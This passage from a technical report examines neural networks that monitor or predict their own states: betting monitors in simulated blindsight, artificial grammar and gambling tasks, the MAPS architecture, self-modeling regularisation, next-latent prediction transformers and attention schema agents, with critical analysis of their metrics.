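| High bets on wrong answers | 4.5 of 20 (22.5%) | 2 of 21.5 (9%) |
| Type 2 d′ | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Bias c | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Advantageous bets | 66% | 48.5% |
| Score for always betting high | 80% | 78.5% |

The supposedly unaware networks distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones almost as well as the other networks do. The main difference is that they bet more cautiously. Since they are usually right, they miss many advantageous bets.

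Fifty percent is also the wrong standard for chance here. With degraded patterns, the networks bet high on 31 percent of trials. If they had placed those high bets at random, about 39 percent of all their bets would have been advantageous, compared with the actual 48.5 percent. A monitor with no type 2 ability could have achieved a higher share than the real one in both conditions by always betting high. The monitor here therefore had type 2 ability even though its share of advantageous bets was below 50 percent. In the digit simulation, the same measure may have made a monitor without that ability appear to have it.

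In *Higher order thoughts in action*, Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012) ran their own signal detection analysis of the model and came to the same view. They found that simulated blindsight gave the monitor "a highly conservative bias" but left its sensitivity intact.

Timmermans and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation differs from the data on GY. With faint stimuli, he bet high on 16 percent of his right answers and 23 percent of his wrong ones, a d′ slightly below zero. With clear stimuli, he bet high on 80 and 20 percent, a d′ of about 1.7. GY seems to have lost the ability to tell his right answers from his wrong ones when the stimuli were faint, while the networks kept it. Timmermans and colleagues respond by citing work by Morten Overgaard and others, who found that the loss appears when patients may choose only between two responses. On a graded scale, patients were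 sensitive but very cautious. If that is right, the simulation may be a fair model of blindsight, although it matches GY's bets for a different reason than his own data suggest.

### Letter strings and card decks

In the next experiment, people memorised strings of letters such as "TSXVPP" without being told that a set of rules called an artificial grammar had generated them. They could then tell new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones better than chance, but they bet poorly on their answers. The betting improved once Persaud and his colleagues explained the rules.

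Pasquali and colleagues used the comparator again, but trained the monitor before the grammar task. During this pre-training, the first-order network received random patterns and learned only half of them, while the monitor learned to bet high when the first-order network's output matched its input. They then reset the first-order network to its starting weights and froze the monitor. The first-order network then learned the grammar in either a short training phase, which represented implicit knowledge, or a long one, which represented explicit knowledge.

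After short training, the networks classified 72 percent of strings correctly and bet advantageously on 56 percent. After long training, they classified 98 percent correctly and bet advantageously on 65 percent. The same calculation as before gives a type 2 d′ of about 0.5 after short training and 1.05 after long training, so discrimination seems to have improved here. The second value is uncertain because the networks made errors on only 2 percent of trials. Always betting high after long training would have been advantageous on 98 percent of trials, compared with the networks' 65 percent.

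The simulation shows more about transfer than about awareness. Timmermans and colleagues repeated it with a test after every block of training and found that the frozen monitor's sensitivity rose as the first-order network learned. What the monitor had learned from random patterns still applied, even though it had never been exposed to a grammatical string.

The third simulation modeled the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player chooses cards from four decks. Some decks pay large rewards but lose money in the long run. In Persaud's version, before turning over each chosen card, the player bets on whether it will win. People usually start choosing good decks well before they start betting well. The gap shrinks when the experimenters ask them specific questions about what each deck pays.

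A comparator can't work here because the input doesn't reveal what the card will be. Pasquali and colleagues connected the monitor to the first-order network's hidden units, as in the digit simulation, and trained both networks during the task. Betting lagged behind deck selection when the monitor's learning rate was low, but followed it closely when the rate was high.

This matches the human curves, but a monitor that learns more slowly than the first network will improve later anyway. And if the better decks also win more often, the base rate of wins rises as deck selection improves, so a monitor could raise its score just by betting high more often.

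### Inside or outside the causal chain

Pasquali and colleagues draw a philosophical conclusion from the contrast between their monitors, starting from a distinction made by the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner. A system can represent the content of its knowledge, for example that a string is grammatical. It can also represent its attitude to that content, for example that it knows this or is only guessing. A representation of the attitude has to include how accurate the knowledge is.

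They argue that a monitor that reads hidden units can't achieve this. The hidden pattern that produces the choice of deck also produces the bet, and training only links particular patterns to high or low bets. The knowledge behind the bet therefore stays inside the causal chain of the first task. The comparator is outside that chain because the first-order network doesn't use the comparator's differences to produce its answer. A conference version, *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2009), describes the comparator as independent of both the task and the quality of the first-order representations.

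This is a change from 2007, when Cleeremans and colleagues had called the monitors that read hidden units wholly independent too.

Timmermans and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Ryan Scott and others, in which people sorted strings no better than chance but judged better than chance whether they had been right. That shouldn't happen if the confidence judgement used only the signal behind the decision. The comparator could make it possible because it keeps the whole pattern of error. A single wrong letter in one string can produce the same total error as slight errors on every unit in another, but the patterns differ.

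*Learning to be conscious*, a later paper by Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, supports the argument on different grounds. It proposes that a metarepresentation must represent the relationship between a representation and what it represents. If neuron B responds to neuron A, B represents A, but it takes a third neuron, C, to represent the link between them. A comparator unit comes close to this, since its activation depends on how well an output matches an input.

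But the argument overstates the causal difference between the two monitors. Removing either one after training would not change the first-order network's answers, and neither can assess an answer without activity from that network. Timmermans and colleagues themselves call the comparator model a hybrid for this reason, and they note that its betting in the grammar task depended on first-order performance, as it would in a purely hierarchical model.

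The comparator's advantage is better information, since it receives both the answer and something to check the answer against. A monitor that reads hidden units has to learn which patterns tend to go with errors. If it could do that for examples outside its training set, it would also carry information about accuracy, but the simulations don't test this. The claim that only an outside monitor represents accuracy therefore depends mostly on what "represents" means.

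### MAPS: adding a monitor to agents that play games

Timmermans and colleagues named two limitations of these models. The networks respond in a single step, and the monitor can't influence the first-order network. A successor, MAPS (Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social learning), addresses both. Juan David Vargas Mazuera developed it with Pasquali, Cleeremans and others, who described it briefly in a chapter of *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), and at greater length in *MAPS* (2025).

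MAPS combines a comparator-based monitor with a "cascade", in which activations build up over 50 small steps. It was tested on the blindsight and grammar tasks, and then on reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The tests on reinforcement learners were meant to show whether a monitor helps the first-order network learn, which is a separate question from whether the monitor's reports are reliable.

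The fullest account of the method is a master's thesis by Vargas Mazuera (2025), *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems*. In the game-playing version, the network reconstructs the screen from its hidden layer, and the comparator subtracts the reconstruction from the real screen. The monitor then bets on the agent's rewards. The correct bet is high if the latest reward, r, exceeds an exponential moving average (EMA) of rewards, and low otherwise. The average is calculated as EMA = 0.45r + 0.55 × (the previous average).

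This monitor's input is an imperfect guide to the correct bet, because an agent can encode the screen accurately and still make a bad move. The base-rate problem also recurs here. The correct bet is low whenever a step earns no points, so a monitor could do well in a game where points are rare by nearly always betting low.

The betting error also adjusts the weights of the main network. MAPS is therefore one of the mixed designs, with a separate monitor whose training changes the network it monitors. The agent's choice of action doesn't depend on the bet, so betting can only help through training. The extra training signal could happen to improve the hidden layer without any use of self-knowledge.

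On the blindsight task, the monitor alone made no significant difference. Accuracy was 95 percent without it and 96 percent with it, over 450 runs each. The cascade alone raised accuracy to 97 percent, and adding the monitor did not change that figure. On the grammar task with short training, the monitor alone raised accuracy from 54 to 57 percent, the cascade alone raised it to 61 percent, and the two together raised it to 62 percent. With longer training, the monitor's own contribution was no longer significant.

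*MAPS* also reports that, with the monitor but no cascade, 86 percent of bets were right in the blindsight task and 83 percent in the grammar task after short training. If bets were scored as in 2010, always betting high would have been right about 96 percent of the time in the blindsight task, so the monitor's 86 percent is unimpressive. In the grammar task, always betting high or always betting low would have been right at most 57 percent of the time, so the monitor's 83 percent would be good evidence of type 2 ability.

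The results from five simplified Atari games are mixed. The table gives the average test scores from *MAPS* after 500,000 training steps, with three runs for each version.

| Game | No additions | Monitor only | Cascade only | Monitor and cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 20.2 | 19.8 | 28.6 | 24.4 |
| Breakout | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Seaquest | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.65 |
| Asterix | 0.71 | 1.91 | 0.59 | 1.38 |
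| Freeway | 24.6 | 16.5 | 24.0 | 21.6 |

The full system significantly beat the plain agent in Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix, but not in Breakout or Freeway. The monitor alone helped significantly only in Asterix, where it did better than the full system. In Space Invaders the cascade did better without the monitor. Seaquest is the best case for combining the monitor and the cascade, because neither helped much alone. In longer runs of a million steps, reported in the chapter in Alon and colleagues' volume, the full system raised the Seaquest score from 1.21 to 6.15.

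Because three runs are very few, the thesis switches to a t-test for the games. With three runs on each side, a difference needs a t-score of about 2.8 to count as significant. The full system's gains in the table just reach that threshold for Space Invaders (2.89) and Asterix (2.80) and easily exceed it for Seaquest (5.46). The difference in the chapter's longer Asterix runs is not significant, with a t-score of 2.15.

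According to the thesis's equations for the game-playing network, the first step of the cascade sets the hidden activations to their full value, and each later step averages that value with a newly computed one. If the input and the weights stay the same, the new value is identical and the cascade changes nothing. Either the program differs from the equations or something other than the cascade explains the gains.

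The multi-agent tests used the monitor without the cascade to limit computation. Adding the monitor raised the agent's score slightly or moderately in three of four environments and made no difference in the fourth. The clearest gain was in a contest for territory, where the average reward rose from 63.5 to 76.5 and the advantage held over ten runs. The best existing system scored higher, at 80.3.

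Vargas Mazuera and his colleagues also trained agents on several games in a row, using a copy of the earlier network as a teacher to limit forgetting. The full method preserved some skill after one new game, but after two or more new games performance on the old ones was close to random.

For the grammar task, the chapter describes a variant in which the monitor was trained in advance on random strings, its weights were saved, and backpropagation through it was switched off while the main network learned the grammar. The gains reported above for that task come from this variant. The chapter takes them as a sign of robustness, but they are hard to explain. If no error passed from the monitor to the main network, the monitor couldn't have taught it anything about the grammar, so the three-point gain from the monitor alone must have come from the pre-training or from some other difference between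 the versions.

### Meaningless states and retrained networks

A betting monitor always places a bet, because its more active output unit determines the bet. Activations of 0.501 and 0.499 produce the same high bet as 0.95 and 0.05. A monitor disconnected from the first network will therefore bet even on made-up hidden patterns, which is a practical counterpart of a higher-order thought without a target.

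A fault that sets all the comparator's units to zero is more misleading, because the monitor then receives exactly the pattern that a perfect reproduction would produce and will probably bet high.

With only two betting units, the second network can't signal that there is nothing to bet on. Timmermans and colleagues point out that even a low bet is ambiguous in people, since someone who says "I'm guessing" isn't saying that the answer is wrong. An engineer could add a third output for unusable states and train it on disconnected or scrambled inputs, but it might still miss kinds of nonsense absent from its training.

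Monitors that read hidden units also go out of date when the first-order network changes. Suppose a monitor gives hidden unit 1 a weight of +3 and hidden unit 2 a weight of −3, and bets high when the sum is positive. If the two units are at 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 2.4 and the bet is high. Swapping the two units in the classifier, together with all their connections, leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, but the monitor now receives 0.1 and 0.9, so the sum is −2.4 and the bet is low. A classifier with five hidden units has 120 such equivalent arrangements, and training from new starting weights could lead to any of them. Brief extra training would usually change the hidden layer less, but the monitor's weights would still fit the old version.

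A comparator is better protected against changes in the first-order network. In the grammar simulation, Pasquali and colleagues reset that network completely and the frozen monitor still worked, because a mismatch means the same thing in the new network as in the old one. However, the monitor's threshold for betting high seems to have become outdated. After long training, the networks were right on 98 percent of strings, but the monitor still bet low on about a third of their correct answers. It had learned this threshold during pre-training, when the first-order network had not learned half the patterns and a low bet was right much more often.

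Continuing to train the monitor alongside the first-order network would keep the monitor's weights and threshold current. The engineer would need a steady supply of answers marked right or wrong, and would have to retest the monitor after every change to the first-order network.

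## A network trained to predict its own activations

The fifteen-output digit classifier described earlier needs no second network, because one hidden layer produces both the digit and the report. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained larger networks of the same design. They wanted to know how the extra task of predicting its own states changes a network, and they expected the network to make those states simpler and so easier to predict.

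### Two ways to lower one error

The final layer of each network has two groups of outputs. One group gives a score for each class, such as the ten digits. The other gives a prediction, â, of the activations, a, in a layer that the experimenters have chosen as the target. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n)(â − a)²

L_c is the classification error. The second term is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual activations, where n is the number of activations in the target. The weights w_c and w_s set how much each task counts.

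Both the predicted activations â and the actual activations a depend on the network's own weights, so training can either improve the prediction or change the activations to fit it. Premakumar and colleagues stress that nothing in the formula favours one over the other.

An invented example with a single hidden unit shows both. Suppose the unit's activation, a, is 2, since many modern units can exceed 1. The network predicts it with the rule â = ka, where k is 0.5, so the prediction is 1 and the squared error is also 1. For simplicity, the example ignores the classification task and lets training adjust a directly, although a real network would adjust it through the weights below the unit.

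The error is (k − 1)²a². When k is 0.5 and a is 2, its slope with respect to k is 2(k − 1)a² = −4, and its slope with respect to a is 2(k − 1)²a = 1. A step size of 0.1 therefore raises k to 0.9 and lowers a to 1.9. A separate monitor learning the same rule would also raise k to 0.9, but its error would not be used to update the classifier, so a would stay at 2.

| | k | a | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
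| Before the step | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| After it, in a self-predicting network | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.036 |
| After it, with a separate monitor | 0.9 | 2 | 0.040 |

Nearly all of the drop in error here comes from the better prediction. If only *a* had changed, the error would still be 0.90. But the self-predicting network also changed the state it was supposed to describe, and the error alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that change.

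### Copying and collapse

The error in the example is zero under copying, where k is 1 whatever the activation a, and under collapse, where a is 0 whatever the value of k. Neither requires the network to have learned anything about itself.

Copying is easy when the target is the last hidden layer, because the prediction units receive the same activations they have to predict. Each prediction unit needs a weight of 1 from its matching hidden unit and 0 from all the others. This table of weights is called the identity matrix.

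A copied report is reliable by the standard set out earlier, because it is accurate and caused by the state it describes. But a wire from the hidden layer to the output would also produce a reliable report, and it would leave the user to interpret the activations, as the quotation version of the same-order theory does.

Collapse, in which a unit's activation becomes constant and the network learns to predict that constant, is a worse problem. If a unit is always at 0 and the network always predicts 0, the prediction is accurate, but the unit's activation doesn't cause it. If someone forced the unit to 5, the network would still predict 0. The same can happen with any constant value that the network can learn as a fixed prediction.

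The classification task rules out total collapse, because a network with the same hidden state for every image would give every image the same label. But a network could still collapse partially by halving all its hidden activations and doubling the weights from them to the digit units. Every digit score would stay the same, while the squared error of an imperfect self-prediction would fall to a quarter of its previous value.

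### Digits, photographs and film reviews

Premakumar and colleagues used three standard classification tasks and trained each variant ten times from different random starting points. They chose networks that are small by current standards, partly because the complexity of small networks is easier to measure.

| Task | Network | Self-prediction weight, w_s | Effect on complexity | Effect on accuracy |
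|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 | Both measures fell, usually further at higher weights | Very small, apart from four breakdowns |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, with an added hidden layer of 2,000 units | 0.5, 1 or 2 | Both fell, but only the second fell steadily as the weight rose | No improvement |
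| IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) | A word-embedding layer and a hidden layer of 128 units | 100 or 500 | Both fell, and further at 500 | Slight improvement, mainly at 500 |

The first complexity measure is the standard deviation of the weights in the final layer. A smaller standard deviation means more weights are close to zero, so more connections have little effect.

The second is the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT, which describes how much the weights can vary around the trained solution. Nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum form a region. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the RLCT. For a single weight w with a loss of w², the region's width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, and λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the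 loss adds nothing to λ. A low RLCT therefore means that many settings of the weights work about equally well, and that the network is in effect using fewer parameters than it has.

Nobody can calculate the RLCT exactly for networks like these. Premakumar and colleagues estimated it by moving the weights randomly near the trained solution and recording how much the loss rose. They chose the settings partly by eye, looking for a loss curve that climbed smoothly to a plateau. The estimate assumes that training has reached a low point of the classification loss. Giving self-prediction a high weight in training can keep the network from reaching one, and then the loss may fall during the random movement and make the network look simpler than it is. This could exaggerate the trend at high self-prediction weights, though probably not by much where accuracy was still close to 100 percent.

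The four breakdowns occurred in the MNIST networks with 64 and 128 hidden units, at self-prediction weights of 20 and 50. These networks classified digits poorly on average, and their RLCT values were anomalous. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that self-prediction crowded out classification.

The formula may partly explain the four breakdowns, because it divides w_s by n. At a weight of 50, each hidden unit's squared error is multiplied by 50/64, or about 0.78, in the smallest network but only by 50/512, or about 0.10, in the largest. This ratio ranged from 0.16 to 0.78 in the breakdowns and was at most 0.20 in the other MNIST networks. It can't be the whole explanation, because the IMDB networks trained normally at ratios of about 0.78 and 3.9. A heavy weight can also make training overshoot. In the one-unit example, multiplying the self-prediction error by 5 would move k from 0.5 past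 1 to 2.5, and the squared error would rise from 1 to about 5.

None of the experiments tested whether a network could use or report its predictions. No part of the network takes â as input, which makes the design a mere sum in Kriegel's terms. Premakumar and colleagues also removed the prediction outputs before measuring complexity. They published results on weights, complexity and classification accuracy, but not on the accuracy of the self-predictions, and they gave no type 2 scores. These results would look the same if all the networks had been copying.

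### Where the simplicity comes from

In a forum post, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, members of the team discuss whether the network simply copies its activations. They report that the prediction weights, W, move towards the identity matrix, I, but that W − I does not shrink to zero. They conclude that the network does not converge to the trivial solution of copying.

A weight matrix W other than the identity I can also copy a network's activations exactly. Suppose two hidden units always have equal activations. If the network predicts each unit as the average of the two, its error is zero, even though all four entries of W are 0.5 and W − I is far from zero.

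A reader of the post asked why training would stop short of the identity if the identity gives the lowest possible error. The team answered that gradient descent finds local optima, which are not the lowest points. But the prediction weights appear only in the self-prediction term. For any given set of activations, every local minimum of the error with respect to these weights is also a global minimum, so they can settle only where the prediction is exact for every pattern in the training data. If W still differs from I after training in a network whose target layer feeds the output directly, as in the MNIST networks, probably either training ended too early or the two matrices differ only in directions that the activations never take.

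The same reader proposed a simpler explanation for the reduced complexity, which is that the network might always guess zero and then shrink its activations. This would amount to activation regularisation, which adds a² to the loss to keep activations small. In the one-unit example, activation regularisation pulls a towards zero with a slope of 2a, and self-prediction pulls it with the same slope multiplied by (k − 1)². The pull from self-prediction is therefore a quarter as strong when k is 0.5, 1 percent as strong when k is 0.9, and zero once the network copies perfectly.

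So any direct pressure towards smaller activations comes from poor self-prediction and fades as the prediction improves. The team acknowledged the resemblance and agreed that plain activation regularisation would be a good comparison, but they had not run it. A second control would give the network an equally demanding extra task unrelated to itself, such as predicting a different network's activations.

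The post compares self-prediction with weight decay, which shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. The team points out that the two methods differ because the gradient for the prediction weights also depends on the activations. But Premakumar and colleagues deleted those weights before taking their measurements. Self-prediction could affect the remaining classifier only through the hidden activations, and the post gives no gradient for those.

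Shrinking activations may not explain everything. Smaller activations lead to smaller changes in the weights they feed, which would keep the distribution of the final layer's weights narrow. But a classifier with smaller activations needs larger weights to produce the same scores, which would widen the distribution. Only measurements of the activations could show which effect was stronger.

### Targets that the network cannot copy

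One way to prevent copying is to make the network predict a state it has not reached yet. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Teoh and colleagues added a small predictor that receives the transformer's present hidden state and the next token, and must predict the next hidden state. Copying the present state isn't enough, because the transformer uses the next state to predict a different token.

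To discourage collapse, they treat the target as a fixed number during each training step. Unlike with a separate monitor, the error can still change the network through the present state, which feeds the predictor. In the one-unit example, fixing only the target would raise a from 2 to 2.1, because a higher a brings the prediction closer to the old target.

Teoh and colleagues also tried a target that was not held fixed. The prediction error fell slightly, by about 0.02, but the hidden states became less useful for predicting later text. On two puzzle tasks, accuracy was high only with fixed targets. This is direct evidence that a network can get better at predicting itself without improving in other ways.

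In this system, the predictions also speed up text generation. The predictor runs ahead of the transformer, predicting several hidden states in a row, and the output layer turns these into draft tokens. The full transformer then checks the draft and keeps the part it accepts. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, generation was up to 3.3 times faster, and the transformer accepted almost five draft tokens per round on text from books.

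The acceptance rate is a better test of self-prediction than the squared error. Near the end of the largest training runs, the error in predicting hidden states rose while the acceptance rate kept improving. Teoh and colleagues suspect that the scale or arrangement of the hidden states had changed. But the predictor forecasts hidden states only to forecast text, and its output doesn't indicate whether the transformer's answer is right.

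*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses the same objective with fixed targets but discards the predictor after training, so the finished model has no self-report. A theoretical paper, *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), gives two reasons why a small error in predicting hidden states may fail to control a model's output. One is collapse, and the other is that the hidden state can drift in directions that do not affect the output.

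Low self-prediction error can also mean that the network is doing little computation. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, inserted a layer that compresses each hidden state into a short code and predicts that code from the earlier ones. Their loss measures how much information in the new code the prediction missed. It was low when a model recited memorised sequences or read random tokens, where the next token is hardest to guess but there is no pattern to infer. It was high when the model had to learn the rules of an unfamiliar artificial language from examples.

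They then added the layer to a language model with 3 billion parameters without changing the model's own weights. When this model wrote step-by-step solutions to maths problems, the solutions with high loss were significantly more likely to be correct. *Engineering Sentience*, discussed earlier, proposes that a monitor should lower its estimate of reliability when it fails to predict the next state. On these problems, that rule would have lowered the estimate for the solutions that were more likely to be correct. A network's errors in predicting its own states may carry type 2 information, but a monitor has to learn from marked answers whether a large error indicates a right or wrong answer.

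### Predicting the effects of damage

A network can also try to predict what would happen if part of it stopped working. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) calls this self-interventional learning. The system disables some of its components, records how its output changes, and fits a self-model to the results. The test is whether the self-model can predict the effects of untried interventions.

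The main experiments used an artificial circuit with 24 components whose roles Tomaszewski had fixed in advance and hidden from the self-model. Some pairs were redundant, so that either component could do the work alone. Others were complementary, so that both had to be present. The damage from a lesion, C, is the average squared change in the circuit's output probability, divided by that probability's normal variance. The interaction between components i and j is

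J = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j)

If removing either member of a redundant pair alone does no damage but removing both causes damage of 0.3, J is 0.3. If removing either member of a complementary pair alone causes damage of 0.3 and removing the other as well adds nothing, J is −0.3. Removing components one at a time can't reveal these relations.

The self-model learned from all 24 single lesions and from 4 to 56 of the 276 possible double lesions. Across 30 randomly generated versions of the circuit, its average error on untried pairs fell from 0.0335 with 4 double lesions to 0.0148 with 56. In a separate experiment, Tomaszewski shuffled the results so that each pair had another pair's outcome. The error was 0.0740, compared with 0.0138 for the correct pairings.

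This task rules out copying in the sense used above, because the circuit's present activations do not include the effect of a lesion that has never happened. It also rules out collapse, because the circuit is fixed, so training to reduce the self-model's error cannot make the circuit easier to predict.

Adding the damage from the two single lesions is still a possible shortcut. The table compares this rule with the learned self-model. Regret scores the choice of which of six pairs to switch off, from 0 for the least damaging pair to 1 for the most damaging.

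| Test | Learned self-model | Adding single-lesion effects |
|---|---|---|
| Error on all untried interventions | 0.0268 | 0.0039 |
| Error on selected interacting cases | 0.0278 | 0.0538 |
| Regret where redundancy matters | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Regret in ordinary cases | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Regret where complementarity matters | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Addition is more accurate overall because most components don't interact. The self-model is clearly useful for redundant pairs, where it identified the direction of the interaction in 58 of 60, but it largely failed to recognise complementary pairs. Its advantage on the interacting cases is hard to attribute to experience with double lesions, since a learned model trained only on single lesions had an even lower error on those cases, 0.0208.

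Despite its name, the self-model is a separate monitor in this report's terms. It is a standard statistical program made of small decision trees, with its own parameters, and it affects the circuit only if someone acts on its predictions. The system has no privileged access to itself, because an outside engineer with the same list of lesions and results could fit the same model and make the same predictions. Tomaszewski acknowledges this, defining self-knowledge as the ability to predict the effects of interventions and disclaiming introspection.

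The study avoids copying by changing both the question and the design. It doesn't show that a self-representing network can learn to answer such questions, but it suggests a way to test one. An engineer could train the network's prediction outputs on the effects of some lesions and test them on the effects of others. A network that only copies its activations would fail this test.

### Is such a network easier for others to model?

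Premakumar and colleagues propose that a network that has made itself easy to predict will also be easier for other agents to predict, and the forum post extends the idea to human overseers. If they are right, self-prediction would make self-reports easier to verify even if the reports were of little use. The paper's experiments don't test this, because they didn't use a second network to predict the first.

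Whether the benefit extends to outside observers depends on how the network lowered its error. Copying the hidden layer doesn't help them, because only observers who can read that layer can copy it, and they could do so with any network. Shrinking the activations would lower an observer's squared error without making the activations more predictable relative to their size. Observers would benefit if the activations had become more regular, for instance if many units now rose and fell together. The RLCT doesn't measure this regularity directly, because it describes how the loss changes when the weights change.

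The closest thing to a direct test involves attention schemas, which are learned predictions of where a network directs its attention. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that other networks could tell a network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones 71 to 81 percent of the time if that network had a schema, but only 53 to 55 percent if it didn't. However, the networks with schemas also had a component that set some attention values to zero, which may have made their patterns easier to recognise whether or not they predicted themselves.

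Teoh and colleagues tested a loss more closely related to activation prediction. After training on taxi routes through Manhattan, an ordinary transformer's hidden states effectively varied in about 160 dimensions, and a self-predicting transformer's in about 53, which would give an outside observer far fewer independent quantities to track. However, a transformer trained to predict several future tokens, without self-prediction, used about 58 dimensions, so predicting further ahead seems to be enough to produce most of the compression.

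A result on children's stories favours self-prediction more clearly. Teoh and colleagues froze several trained transformers and fitted simple readouts to their hidden states to predict tokens up to 20 places ahead. Over long distances, the readouts worked best on the self-predicting transformers, beating those fitted to transformers trained to predict several tokens. The self-predicting transformers' hidden states therefore seem easier for an outside system to use, at least for predicting what the model will read or write next. The experiment did not test whether they also make it easier to tell when the model is wrong.

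## A self-model module inside a larger agent

An engineer can also give an agent a module that models another part of the agent, and train the whole agent together. The module has its own weights, like a separate monitor, but its errors also train the rest of the agent, as in a self-predicting network. Its output often helps control what the agent does.

In Farrell and colleagues' attention schema networks, a module both predicts and edits the network's attention. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* describes agents with a module that summarises the agent's internal state and a confidence output that takes the summary as input.

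| Question | Attention schema network | Agent with a self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Own parameters? | Yes | Yes |
| What does it read? | The image after the network has applied attention to it | The agent's memory, its planned action and two measures of uncertainty |
| Does its error change the rest of the agent? | Yes, with 5 percent of the weight in training | Probably, since it is part of the agent's training loss |
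| Does its output affect behaviour? | Yes, by switching off parts of the attention | In the lesion experiment, only through the agent's bets |

An experimenter can remove the module because it has a clear boundary. Any resulting loss of ability is harder to interpret, because the rest of the agent learned to work with the module in place.

### A model of the agent's own attention

In a transformer, attention is a table of numbers that sets how strongly each part of the input influences the processing of every other part. An attention schema is a simplified model of attention that tracks where attention is directed and predicts how it will change.

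The idea comes from *The attention schema theory* (Webb and Graziano, 2015), which argues that the brain must control its attention, that efficient control requires an internal model, and that the brain therefore almost certainly models its attention. The brain similarly uses a model of the body to control the limbs. *Illusionism Big and Small* classes the theory as a higher-order one because modelling attention means applying one cognitive process to another, although the model is not a deliberate thought.

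*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) separates the theory's claim that the schema helps to control attention from its claim that the same schema supplies the information behind statements such as "I am aware of X". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) extends the second claim to machines. An AI system with a schema might report a mind focusing on the user's words, and it would be reporting what its schema contains.

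The first claim could be true without the second, since a schema could steer attention without any connection to the system's reports. A report that matches the schema may still misdescribe the system's attention. Graziano holds that the schema leaves out the machinery of attention, and that this is why people describe awareness as vague and non-physical.

*The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) tested the claim about control with a game. A ball falls down a 10-by-10-pixel grid, changing direction at an unpredictable moment, and the agent has to catch it with a paddle. Random noise fills the grid except inside a movable 3-by-3-pixel window that represents attention. A second grid, which serves as the schema, displays the window's position. The agent doesn't have to learn this schema, because the game draws it correctly at every step.

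The agent gained half a point for each step on which the window contained the ball and lost half a point otherwise. After training, it scored about 3.5 out of a possible 5. Its score fell sharply when Wilterson and Graziano blanked the schema, so it had come to rely on the schema. Agents trained with a blank schema from the start reached only about 0.4, so they couldn't easily learn to do without one, even though the noise-free patch in the main grid gave some indication of where the window was.

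Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, tested whether an agent would develop a schema by itself. In their version, the second grid contains a black square that starts at the attention window's position, and the agent then moves the square and the window separately. After training, another network could work out the window's position from the square alone 61 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent by guessing. It succeeded 60 percent of the time from the noisy picture alone and 81 percent from both together. The square therefore gave useful but partial information about the window's position.

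| Condition | Tracking reward (maximum 4) | Catching reward (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Square under the agent's control | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Exact copy of the window instead | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Square moved at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Square removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| No square during training | −0.39 | −0.84 |

Removing the square left the agent worse at tracking than an agent that had never had it. The agent had never learned to act on an empty second grid, so some of the damage probably came from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Piefke and colleagues therefore consider random movement the better control, although a randomly moving square can mislead the agent and still carries some information. It starts in the right place and moves down one row per step, as the window does, and the other network could find the window from it 40 percent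 of the time.

The square mattered most at intermediate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the window was black, the window was obvious from the picture, and moving the square at random did little harm. Even then, the way the agent itself moved the square carried information about the window. Finding information about a system's state inside the system therefore doesn't show that the system depends on that information.

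### Judging and cooperating with other networks

A model of attention might also help an agent predict others, or help them predict it. Farrell and colleagues tested this with a network from *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023). A recurrent module, which carries information forward from step to step, receives the result of applying attention to the input. One set of layers uses the module's output to predict the final attention. Another set turns the same output into a mask of ones and zeros that switches off some attention values.

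Liu and colleagues compared five ways of connecting a self-model module to attention in cooperative games. The version in which the module controlled attention did best, but they called its advantage marginal and the results preliminary.

No other part of the network uses the prediction, so deleting the prediction layers after training would not change the network's behaviour. Deleting the recurrent module would remove the mask as well as the prediction. Control and self-description both depend on the recurrent module, but the network could still control its attention well while describing it badly.

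Farrell and colleagues trained networks, the senders, to sort photographs into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. They recorded each sender's attention on test photographs and made a scrambled copy of every record. A second network, the receiver, had already learned to sort different photographs. They then retrained only its last layers to tell real records from scrambled ones. Receivers did much better when the sender had a schema. The full results also show the effect of the receiver's own schema.

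| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% correct | 70.6% correct |
| Sender without a schema | 54.6% correct | 52.8% correct |

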